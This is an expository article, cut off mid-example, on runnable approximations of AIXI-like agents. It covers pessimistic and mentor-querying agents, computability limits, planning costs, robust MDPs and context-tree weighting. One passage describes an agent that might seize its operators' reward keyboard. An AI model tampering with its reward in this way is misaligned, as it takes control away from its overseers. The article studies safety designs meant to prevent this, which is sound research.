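# Running pessimistic and mentor-querying agents: computable approximations and small experiments

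## What the idealised agents are and why they cannot be run

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent chooses actions, receives observations and numerical rewards, and learns to earn more reward. One branch of the theory ignores limits on computing power and asks how an ideal learner would behave in a world about which it knows almost nothing. Its best-known answer is AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Later designs keep AIXI's mathematics but make the agent more cautious. A pessimistic agent plans for the worst of the worlds it still considers plausible. A mentor-querying agent, when unsure, lets a trusted human or a known-safe program choose the action. In their general form, these agents reason over every computable world, which no computer can do. Researchers have run only smaller versions, which use a short list of candidate worlds or a handful of neural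 networks instead.

### One history and no restarts

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history. A world-model $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ to the next observation and reward, given the whole history and the latest action.

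Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes a finite set of states, with the next state depending only on the current state and action. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop that assumption. They argue that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees the same state twice, and that in a changing environment, an action the mentor took in the past may no longer be safe. Without the assumption, the environment can be unusual. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, mention one that gives a reward only when the agent's latest action correctly labels the current step number as prime or composite. The agent also gets only one history, because the environment does not restart after a failure as a video game would.

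The value of a policy $\pi$ in a world $\nu$ is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t} r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value in that range too.

### Averaging over possible worlds

The agent does not know the true environment, $\mu$. It starts with a model class $\mathcal{M}$, the set of world-models it considers, and gives each model $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$. After each step, Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The updated weights are the posterior, $w(\nu \mid h_{<t})$. The Bayes mixture $\xi$ predicts by averaging the models' predictions under these weights.

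Such a mixture learns quickly if the class contains the true model $\mu$, a condition called realizability. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) reproduces a proof that, under this condition, the mixture's expected squared prediction errors, summed over the agent's entire life, total at most $-\ln w(\mu)$. If the true model has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the lifetime total is at most about 6.9. Without realizability, the bound gains a term for the mismatch between $\mu$ and the best model available, and that term can grow without limit. The bound also covers only predictions along the actions that the agent takes, so it doesn't limit errors about actions the agent never tries.

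To act, the agent looks ahead. Expectimax is a search tree that takes the maximum over the agent's own actions and the average over the environment's replies, down to some horizon $m$:

$$a_t^{*} = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\;\xi(o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}\mid a_1\ldots a_{t+m})$$

AIXI is this rule with the largest class for which the theory works. Its $\xi$ is the universal mixture, a weighted average of all semicomputable world-models ("semicomputable" is defined below). Each model $\nu$ has weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. Simple worlds therefore start with more weight, and the error bound becomes $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Realizability is now a very weak assumption, since it requires only that the world be computable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,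 2026) notes that AIXI is optimal only on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

### Traps, and what a mentor adds

AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to increase its total reward, and sometimes it stops too early. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else it gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a prior of one half to "forever". At first, trying action 1 once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so the agent should explore. Suppose it also tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. The posterior probability of "forever" is then 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.46, compared with 0.5 for staying with action 0. The agent then has no reason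 to try action 1 again, even if it starts giving a reward of 1 at step 101.

One could force the agent to explore more. This does no lasting harm in an ergodic environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodicity, but the real world has traps, which are low-reward states from which the agent cannot return. Imagine two worlds that each have two doors and differ only in which door opens on a trap. The agent cannot learn which door is safe until it has opened one, so whichever it picks, it is trapped for good in one of the two worlds. For this reason, Cohen and Hutter note, no agent in general environments can have a regret bound, a limit on how far its total reward falls short of the best possible from the start. Aiming for a weaker guarantee does not remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption,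 an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable world ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

A mentor breaks the symmetry between the doors by providing knowledge that the agent could otherwise get only by walking through one of them. When the agent wants to explore, it lets the mentor pick the action and observes what follows. The mentor need not be an expert at earning reward, but it must avoid traps, which it can do without being able to point them out. Cohen and colleagues argue that people in a complex environment may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions because these are long and unfamiliar, and might fail to recognise one that somebody else had begun. They therefore favour a mentor who acts over one who vetoes, but concede that a veto is better where the mentor can spot danger as it arises.

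Their own agent, Mentee, asks its mentor for help with a probability that falls to zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor is, but when it pursues reward on its own, it could still generalise badly and fall into a trap. Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent to address this risk, and they prove that it probably causes no event of a kind that has never happened before.

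### What exactly is incomputable

The first obstacle to running these agents is the universal mixture. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) treats the simpler version without actions, Solomonoff's prior $M$. $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal computer fed random bits produces output beginning with the string $x$. It can be approximated by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-|p|}$ each time a program $p$ of length $|p|$ finishes printing $x$. The running total rises towards $M(x)$, but we can never tell how far it still has to go, because a program that has not yet printed $x$ may still do so. A function that a program can approximate from below in this way is called lower semicomputable.

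No program can compute $M$. Suppose one could. Then another program could use it to produce a sequence of bits, printing 0 whenever $M$ gives the next bit more than an even chance of being 1, and printing 1 otherwise. $M$ would assign the first $t$ bits of this sequence a probability of at most $2^{-t}$, which tends to 0 as $t$ grows. But the sequence is computable, so it has a fixed positive weight in the mixture, and the probability $M$ assigns to its first $t$ bits can never fall below that weight, which is a contradiction.

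Normalisation makes approximation harder, because a prediction, like a posterior weight, is one such quantity divided by another. Both climb at unknown speeds, so their ratio can rise and fall before it settles. Some programs also stop printing partway, which leaves the predictions for the next symbol summing to less than one. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points out that no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probabilities, so these programs cannot be removed beforehand. Rescaling the predictions at every step works and makes them only slightly less computable. A tidier repair is a mixture that counts only the programs that go on printing for ever, but it is much less computable. Leike and Hutter show that for some choices of universal computer, no program can even converge on it.

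AIXI has to plan as well as predict. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove it incomputable with another diagonal argument. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, some computable world would contain a copy of that program. This world gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, and 1 forever after the first deviation. As AIXI follows its policy, it learns to predict zeros, so its estimate of its future reward falls towards zero. But the expected value of deviating is always at least the prior weight of this world. Deviating therefore eventually becomes optimal, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's policy.

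AIXI as first defined is not even limit computable. A function is limit computable if some program prints guesses that converge on the right answer, even though nothing indicates when they are close. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), requires any ideal of a perfect agent to meet this standard, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything beyond it. AIXI fails for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly equal value, and confirming an exact tie is harder than finding which of two unequal numbers is larger. Second, the original definition of value over an endless future counts only futures in which the world never ends. An agent using that definition would reject a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world in favour of a tiny reward in a world that continues but gives it nothing more.

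Both faults can be fixed. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best does not need to detect ties, and a recursive definition of value counts rewards as they arrive, whether or not the world later ends. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable. Leike and Hutter's results are as follows.

| Object | How closely a computer can approach it |
|---|---|
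| Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ | from below, with unknown error |
| Predictions from $M$ | in the limit, from no fixed side |
| The mixture without programs that stop | not even in the limit, for some universal computers |
| AIXI, exact, original value, endless future | not even in the limit, for some universal computers |
| AIXI within $\varepsilon$, recursive value | in the limit |
| Best policy within $\varepsilon$ for one known world with proper probabilities | computable |

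Wyeth and Hutter show that, for non-negative rewards that include zero, the recursive value equals the lowest expected return over all the proper probability distributions that the defective one allows. AIXI in this form is therefore already pessimistic, but only about the probability that its programs fail to assign. Wyeth and Hutter add that treating this missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

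The last row of the table matters most for anyone who wants to run an agent. If the world-model is known and proper, a planner can in principle handle an unbounded future, because discounting lets it stop at a finite horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after 459 steps carries less than one per cent of the total weight. In practice, the search tree is too large. According to Veness and colleagues, the computation needed for plain expectimax grows as the number of combinations of action, observation and reward, raised to the power of the horizon. Four actions and four possible observation-reward pairs make 16 combinations, which gives about 17 million branches at a horizon of 6. At 459 steps, the number of branches has more than 550 digits.

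Some algorithms approach AIXI from below as they are given more computing, and converge to it in the limit. Genewein and colleagues still class them as impractical in 2026, because the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each linear gain.

### What a runnable version has to replace

The model class has to shrink first. With a finite class the normalising sum is finite, and Veness and colleagues note that the agent can update all its weights at each step in time proportional to the number of models. But realizability, the assumption that the class contains the true environment, is then a substantive claim about the world, whereas for the universal class it is nearly a formality. Even the universal class leaves some environments out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) observes that the universal mixture is semicomputable, and so belongs to its own class,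 but the AIXI agent is not, so AIXI cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI. A small class leaves out far more, and Cohen and Hutter say that their pessimistic agent is tractable only when the class is very simple.

The planner cannot search the full expectimax tree, so it has to shorten the horizon or sample a few futures instead of averaging over all of them. It may then miss a trap that lies beyond the horizon or on a branch it did not sample, even when the world-model represents the trap correctly.

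An agent with a mentor also needs a rule for when to ask. Mentee uses expected information gain, which measures how far its beliefs would shift if the mentor took over for a while, and computes it for takeovers of every length. The pessimistic agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, works out what that mentor would earn in that world, and compares the result with its own worst-case value. Both rules depend on the posterior and on simulated futures, so errors in approximating either one carry over to the decision about when to ask. For example, if every world-model in a small class predicts that a certain door is safe, the world-models contribute nothing to the expected information gain from asking about it, even if the door is dangerous.

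## The pessimistic agent's own algorithm and its cost

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that would approximate their pessimistic agent, given enough computing time. It replaces the infinite sums in the agent's definition with finite ones, but it still searches every possible future up to a horizon. Its worst case is also harsher than the definition's. Cohen and Hutter report no experiment with the algorithm.

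### The plausible set and the worst-case plan

At each step $t$, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$ between 0 and 1. These models form the plausible set, $\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}$. The agent then looks for the policy whose worst result across the set is best:

$$\pi_t^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

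The minimum in this formula is the pessimistic value of the policy $\pi$. The agent takes only the first action of the best policy, then updates its posterior and plans again at the next step.

The threshold $\beta$ controls how pessimistic the agent is. When $\beta$ is near 0, the set contains only the most probable model and the agent relies on it entirely, while a $\beta$ near 1 also lets in unlikely models. One reason to limit $\beta$ is that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good in experiments by Gaskett (2003), which Cohen and Hutter cite.

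Cohen and Hutter illustrate the intended effect with an agent whose operators type its rewards on a keyboard. Two world-models explain the rewards so far. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and in the other it depends on which keys are pressed. An agent that averaged over both might try to seize the keyboard, if only to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its plausible set gives this plan a low value, because the operators would be dissatisfied. The argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter don't claim that it is conclusive.

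### When the agent asks its mentor

An agent that plans for the worst has little reason to try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it what else is possible. The agent keeps a second class $\mathcal{P}$ of mentor-models, policies the mentor might be following. It gives this class its own prior and updates the posterior only on steps where the mentor acts.

The two values that the agent compares at every step are $X_t$, the return of a randomly drawn mentor-model in a randomly drawn world-model, and $Y_t$, the pessimistic value of its own best plan. It also draws a random positive number $Z_t$, which must have some chance of being arbitrarily small and some chance of exceeding 1. A uniform draw between 0 and 2 will do. The agent asks the mentor to act if

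$$X_t > Y_t + Z_t \quad\text{or}\quad Y_t = 0.$$

Drawing a single model in this way is called Thompson sampling. It makes the agent ask fairly often when there is a real chance that the mentor would do much better, even if the mentor has no such advantage on average over all models. The noise $Z_t$ makes asking more likely as the gap between $X_t$ and $Y_t$ grows. If $Y_t$ is 0, every plan the agent could follow earns nothing under at least one plausible model, so its own planning gives it no grounds for choosing, and it always hands control to the mentor.

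### A bandit with three models

In a two-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, and receives a reward each time. Suppose the agent has three world-models and cares only about the next reward ($\gamma = 0$), which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Model | Posterior | Mean reward, safe arm | Mean reward, risky arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
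| C | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |

At $\beta = 0.6$, model A alone passes the threshold, so the agent plans as if A were true and takes the risky arm. At $\beta = 0.9$, it needs both A and B, which together hold 0.95 of the posterior. The lowest mean under these two models is 0.1 for the risky arm and 0.6 for the safe arm, so the agent takes the safe arm. An agent that averaged over all three models, as AIXI does, would take the risky arm, because the risky arm's average is 0.655 and the safe arm's is 0.595.

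Suppose the agent also has a mentor and believes that the mentor always takes the risky arm. At $\beta = 0.9$, $Y$ is 0.6. With probability 0.7 the agent draws model A, which makes $X$ equal to 0.9, and it then asks the mentor when $Z$ is below 0.3. This has probability 0.15 if $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 2. If the agent draws B or C, $X$ is at most 0.1 and it does not ask. The probability of asking is therefore $0.7 \times 0.15 = 0.105$, or about once in ten steps. At $\beta = 0.6$ the agent never asks, since $Y$ is already 0.9. With all three models in the set, $Y$ drops to 0.5 and the probability of asking rises to 0.14.

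A single demonstration can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose each arm pays either 1 or 0, with the means in the table. If the mentor takes the risky arm and gets 1, the posterior of A rises to 0.96, and the agent takes the risky arm at the next step. If the mentor gets 0, the posterior of A falls to 0.20 and that of B rises to 0.65. The agent then needs all three models to reach a combined posterior above 0.9. It stays with the safe arm, and its probability of asking the mentor falls to 0.04.

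### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter state two theorems about the long run. They assume that the true environment $\mu$ is in the model class, that the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ is among the mentor-models, and that true rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. Then, with probability 1, the agent's value $V^{\pi^\beta}_\mu$ eventually comes at least arbitrarily close to the mentor's, and may exceed it:

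$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\; V^{\pi^{\beta}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^{m}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\;\ge\;0$$

Also with probability 1, the chance of asking the mentor tends to 0.

The proof starts from the fact that, as the history grows, each world-model in a Bayesian mixture either loses all its posterior weight or comes to predict the agent's entire future correctly. After enough time, every model in the plausible set therefore predicts correctly what will happen under the agent's own behaviour, though it may still be wrong about what would happen if the mentor took over.

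Suppose, for contradiction, that the mentor would do better than the agent by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps. The posterior weight of the truth never sinks to zero, so at each of those steps the agent has a reasonable chance of drawing the true world-model and the true mentor-model and then asking. Sometimes it asks for many steps in a row, and so sees enough of the mentor's next $k$ steps for all its plausible models to predict them. If the mentor's advantage came from those $k$ steps, then copying the mentor for $k$ steps and returning to the agent's own policy would have a higher pessimistic value than the agent's policy. This is impossible, because the agent's policy has the highest pessimistic value by definition. The advantage must therefore come from after step $k$, and this holds for every $k$. But discounting makes everything after $k$ steps worth at most $\gamma^k$,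 which is smaller than the fixed margin when $k$ is large enough.

Once the gap has closed, $X$ rarely exceeds $Y + Z$, and the agent stops asking for that reason. The agent also asks when $Y = 0$, but this can happen only finitely many times, because the pessimistic value of its policy approaches the policy's true value, which the minimum on true rewards keeps above zero.

Neither theorem gives a time by which any of this happens. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, apart from bounds on prediction error.

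The agent can match the mentor's performance without imitating the mentor. Cohen and Hutter consider a mentor who flips a fair coin at every step to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2. They show that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of $\beta$, so an observer who watched for long enough could tell even an extremely pessimistic agent from the mentor.

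### Respecting precedent

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. An event $E$ is a set of histories that each end in an action. In a blog post about Cohen and Hutter's paper, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead". The theorem states that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause $E$ unless an action chosen by the mentor has already caused it. The designers need only an upper limit on how hard it would be to compute whether a history belongs to $E$, not a definition of $E$ itself.

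The proof uses an imaginary world, $\mu_E$, that behaves like the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 from then on. Until $E$ happens, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights, $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. Whenever $\mu_E$ is in the plausible set, any plan that starts by causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any plan with a positive worst-case value, and if no plan has one, then $Y = 0$ and the mentor chooses.

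The agent can therefore cause $E$ first only if $\mu_E$ has dropped out of the plausible set, and this cannot happen while its posterior weight exceeds $1-\beta$. Such a drop is unlikely, because evidence from the true world seldom counts heavily against the true model. The probability that the posterior weight of $\mu$ ever falls to $1/c$ of its initial value is at most $1/c$. Together, these facts give

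$$P\big(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first}\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

If the true world has prior weight $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.1$, then keeping the bound on failure at 5% requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.00005$, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.99995. The product $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$, which can be tiny in a rich model class. If it were $2^{-100}$, $\beta$ would have to be within about $4 \times 10^{-32}$ of 1.

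Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while and then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If this raised $w(\mu)$ to 0.9, a $\beta$ of 0.9955 would be enough in the example. But the mentor-only period wouldn't improve $c_E$, since a history without $E$ contains no evidence about what follows $E$.

The theorem also requires $\mu_E$ to be in the model class. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, such as polynomial time, and by considering only events that a program can check for within matching limits. With a smaller class, the bound covers only events whose $\mu_E$ is in the class.

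To cover harms that occur long after the action that causes them, Cohen proposes treating "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause $E$ with at least a certain probability" as an event. But this event may be much harder to compute than $E$, and so may fall outside the class. The theorem also stops protecting against the agent causing $E$ if the mentor causes it once and the rewards continue, because the agent's experience then refutes $\mu_E$.

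Cohen is also unsure how useful the agent would be if $\beta$ were high enough to give confidence that it is safe. It would need more observations before it began to act, and it might never become much better than a human. Cohen's intuition is that a much lower $\beta$ would be enough to prevent the agent from seizing the keyboard.

### Computing the posterior up to a threshold

The published algorithm has two parts. The first finds the plausible set without computing the full posterior, which would require an infinite sum. It goes through the world-models in order of prior weight, multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability the model assigned to all past observations and rewards, and adds the result to a running total. It also tracks the combined prior weight of the models it has not yet checked. Since probabilities never exceed 1, those models can add at most their combined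 prior weight to the total, so the true normalising sum lies between the running total and the running total plus that weight.

After checking each model, the algorithm tests whether it can stop. A checked model certainly outranks all the unchecked ones if its weight is at least the prior weight of the next unchecked model. The algorithm collects models that meet this condition, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds the threshold even under the largest possible normalising sum. It then confirms that the set would fall short without its last member, even under the smallest possible sum. If either test fails, it checks another model.

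How long this takes depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the true model is seventh on the list and gave each of 20 past observations a probability of one half, and no other model explains them nearly as well. If the $i$-th model has a prior weight of $2^{-i}$, the algorithm can stop after 31 models at $\beta = 0.9$. If the weight is $1/(i(i+1))$, which shrinks more slowly, it must check about 530 million. Each further observation of this kind adds one model to the first figure and doubles the second. The algorithm also assumes that a computer can evaluate each model's probabilities, which is not true of the semicomputable models in the universal mixture.

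### Searching every future

The second part of the algorithm plans. For an error of at most $\varepsilon$, discounting lets it stop at a horizon of

$$k=\lceil\log_{\gamma}\varepsilon\rceil$$

steps. The algorithm lists every possible history of that length and computes its discounted reward. Then it works backwards to the present, choosing the best action at each point under the worst plausible model.

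With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the horizon is 22 steps. If there are two actions, each with two possible results, then each step has four outcomes and there are $4^{22}$ histories, or about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$. A computer that handled a billion histories per second would need nearly five hours to choose one action. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 doubles the horizon to 44 steps and squares the number of histories, and the same computer would need about ten billion years.

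The agent must still decide whether to ask the mentor. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and runs the first routine with that number as the threshold, so the last model to enter the set is a random draw from the posterior. In the bandit example, a draw of 0.8 would select model B, because A's posterior weight is only 0.70. The agent draws one model of the world and one of the mentor this way, then adds up the results over all histories of length $k$ to get $X$. Ignoring the distant future can make both $X$ and $Y$ too low by up to $\varepsilon$. It can also make $Y$ exactly 0 when the only guaranteed rewards lie beyond the horizon, which triggers an unnecessary request to the mentor.

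In the blog post, Cohen warns that heuristic approximations to the agent might ruin the safety results. The post suggests replacing the minimum with an adversary, a search process that takes the agent's plan and looks for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the plan turn out badly. Cohen (2023), in the thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, identifies a need for faster ways to quantify uncertainty and offers one for Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves with error bars. The new method's running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data, while the standard method's grows with the cube. The thesis abstract reports that the new method outperforms other fast approximations in tests on regression problems.

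### One worst model or a new one at every step

The algorithm doesn't compute quite the same thing as the definition. In the definition, the minimum stands outside the expected value of the whole future, so a single world-model has to be the worst from beginning to end. In the algorithm, a minimum appears at every step of the backward calculation:

$$V_{h}\;\leftarrow\;\max_{a}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}}\;\sum_{o,r}\nu(o,r\mid h_{<t}\,h\,a)\;V_{h a o r}$$

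Here $h$ is an imagined continuation of the history. The plausible set stays the same throughout the search, but the worst model in it can change from one step to the next.

The smallest example has two steps and one action. Model 1 predicts a reward of 1 and then 0, while model 2 predicts 0 and then 1. Without discounting, the total is 1 under either model, so the definition gives a value of 1. The algorithm uses model 2 for the first step and model 1 for the second, so it gets 0. The agent therefore concludes that $Y = 0$ and asks its mentor, although both models predict a total reward of 1. No learner could believe in the future that gives this value, because a first reward of 0 would already have refuted model 1.

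The exact zeros make this case extreme. If each model's low reward were 0.1 instead of 0, the definition would give 1.1 and the algorithm 0.2, with no automatic request. In general, the algorithm's worst-case value is never higher than the definition's, because the algorithm can always choose the same model at every step. This can only lower the agent's estimate $Y$, so the agent tends to ask more often.

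Research on robust Markov decision processes has dealt with the same distinction for decades. In these problems the states are known but the transition probabilities are uncertain, and the planner prepares for the worst probabilities in some set. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes the worst case as an adversary, which is static if it picks the probabilities once and dynamic if it may pick again at every step. Working backwards with a minimum at each step gives the correct answer if the set is "rectangular", meaning that a choice made in one situation never restricts the choices in another. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains that rectangularity is still the usual condition for extending standard planning methods to the robust case. A set of complete world-models is generally not rectangular, because choosing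 a model for today's prediction also fixes the prediction for tomorrow.

Iyengar gives an example in which rectangularity leads to an absurd result. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green. Somebody draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. The chance of red is 1/3. Suppose the number of blue balls is between 15 and 45. With 15 blue balls, the chance that the ball is not green is 1/2. With 45, the chance that a non-green ball is red is 2/5. A dynamic adversary can use 15 for the first stage and 45 for the second, even though no single urn has both compositions, and so lower the chance of red to 1/5.

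Other work in this field resembles the pessimistic agent more closely. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with first using confidence regions, which are ranges of transition probabilities that fit past data at a chosen level of confidence. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem derive such a region from an observed history and look for the policy with the best worst-case performance over it. The region serves the same purpose as the plausible set, but it is based on a confidence level rather than a posterior.

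The reason to accept a harsher worst case is that it is easier to compute. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that planning against one fixed worst model can be NP-hard with only two models, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof takes a classic hard problem, splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, and turns it into a planning problem. Suppose there are six stages with losses of 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1. At each stage, action 0 incurs the loss under model 1 but not under model 2, and action 1 does the reverse. A policy that chooses all its actions in advance incurs some of the losses under one model and the rest under the other. The best such policy splits the total of 10 evenly, for a worst case of 5. If the worst model can change at every stage, each stage incurs its full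 loss whatever the action, so the worst case is 10 and no search is needed.

Li's result applies to policies that ignore the past, whereas the pessimistic agent remembers everything. Li cites an earlier proof that planning with memory is also NP-hard if the number of models can grow. In the example, an agent with memory would know after the first stage which model was right, and would incur a cost of at most 3. The algorithm computes 10 even for this agent, because it keeps using models that the imagined history has already ruled out. Ignoring what the agent would learn is another drawback of the per-step minimum.

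Taking the minimum adds little to the running time. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states and ten actions, ordinary planning took about 4.7 seconds and robust planning took 8 to 9 seconds. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm is slow because it treats every history as a separate situation.

### Which proofs carry over

The precedent argument seems to hold for the algorithm too. If $\mu_E$ is in the plausible set and the agent considers an action that would cause $E$, the per-step minimum can use $\mu_E$ now and at every later step, which produces a future without reward. The action therefore has a value of 0, as in the original proof. The agent either prefers another action or finds that $Y = 0$ and asks the mentor. Stopping at the horizon doesn't weaken this, since leaving out later rewards can't raise the value above 0.

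Cohen and Hutter do not prove mentor-level performance for the per-step version. Their proof shows that each plausible model individually eventually predicts the agent's future correctly, but the algorithm's worst case combines several models. The theorem may well extend to this version, because switching between models should make little difference once they all agree about that future. The result that requests die out has the same gap, because its proof depends on the performance theorem and on $Y$ reaching 0 only finitely often.

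The performance theorem has a problem even for the agent as defined. Its proof treats the agent's policy as the one with the highest pessimistic value. But the agent replans at every step, and the policy formed by the first actions of successive plans may not have the highest pessimistic value. One example is a game of repeated rounds with a discount factor of 0.5. In each round the agent first chooses a room and gets a reward of 0.2 for either choice. The left room then gives 0.45. In the right room, the agent sees a fair coin flip and either takes a safe 0.4 or places a bet. Under one model the bet gives 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, and under the other these rewards are reversed. Each model has a posterior of one half, and $\beta$ is 0.9.

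Before the flip, always betting is worth 0.5 on average under either model, so the agent chooses the right room. After the flip, the bet pays only 0.1 under one of the models, so the agent plans again and takes the safe 0.4. It learns nothing about the bet and repeats the mistake in every round. Now suppose that the mentor always chooses the left room and would take the safe option in the right one, and that the agent knows this. The agent never asks the mentor, because its own plan always looks at least as good as the mentor's. In the second step of each round, it keeps earning 0.4, while the mentor would earn 0.45.

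This game meets the theorem's stated assumptions, so the theorem appears to need a further condition that rules out such changes of plan. The per-step algorithm avoids the mistake by working backwards. It finds that the agent will take the safe option after either result of the flip, so it values the right room at 0.4 and goes left.

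## Context-tree weighting and Monte Carlo planning

Cohen and Hutter's algorithm checks world-models one by one and then searches every possible future, and both steps take far too long. In 2010, Veness and colleagues built the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. They replaced the universal class of models with a large family of simple models that a program can average over exactly, and they replaced the full search with random sampling. Their agent has no mentor and maximises average reward, so it isn't cautious, but a runnable pessimistic agent could reuse much of it.

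### Averaging over suffix trees

The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each bit of the next observation and reward from the bits just before it. A prediction suffix tree determines how far back to look. Starting at the root, the program follows the branch labelled with the latest bit, then the branch labelled with the bit before that, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit is 1. Branches can end at different depths, which keeps the model small. *Bayesian context trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three symbols and a memory of up to five steps, where a tree needs 26 parameters and a full table needs 486.

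Each leaf learns its probability by counting. If it has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator predicts

$$P(\text{next bit is }1)=\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

A new leaf assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being 1. This rises to 3/4 after a single 1 and to 7/8 after three 1s in a row. The product of a leaf's successive predictions is the probability of all the bits that have reached it, $P_{kt}$, and the product across the leaves is the tree's probability for the whole history. The string also includes the agent's actions, so that predictions can depend on them, but the leaves don't predict or count them.

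There are two such trees with a maximum depth of 1, five with a maximum depth of 2, and about 210 billion with a maximum depth of 6. The agent of Veness and colleagues used depths of 32 to 96. Context-tree weighting averages over all the trees without listing them. It stores one large tree with counts at every node, and works from the bottom up to give each node $n$ a weighted probability:

$$P_w^{n}=\tfrac12\,P_{kt}^{n}+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

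The first term covers the trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers those that split there into $n0$ and $n1$. At the maximum depth no split is possible, so $P_w^n$ equals $P_{kt}^n$. At the root, the formula gives the exact Bayesian average over all the trees. A tree's prior weight is $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of its nodes above the maximum depth, so simple trees start with more weight, as short programs do in AIXI. A new bit changes the counts only along one path from root to leaf, so an update at depth 96 involves 97 nodes.

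The method works because a tree's probability is a product over its leaves. Any left subtree can pair with any right subtree, so the sum over all pairs equals the sum over left subtrees times the sum over right subtrees.

Realizability now means that the next observation and reward depend only on a fixed number of recent steps, by rules that never change. If this holds and the trees are deep enough, the total squared prediction error grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

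### Six bits and two trees

One example is the string 010101, preceded by a 1, with a maximum depth of 1. This depth allows only two trees, one that ignores the context and one that splits on the previous bit.

Without a split, a single leaf sees all six bits, and its predictions multiply to

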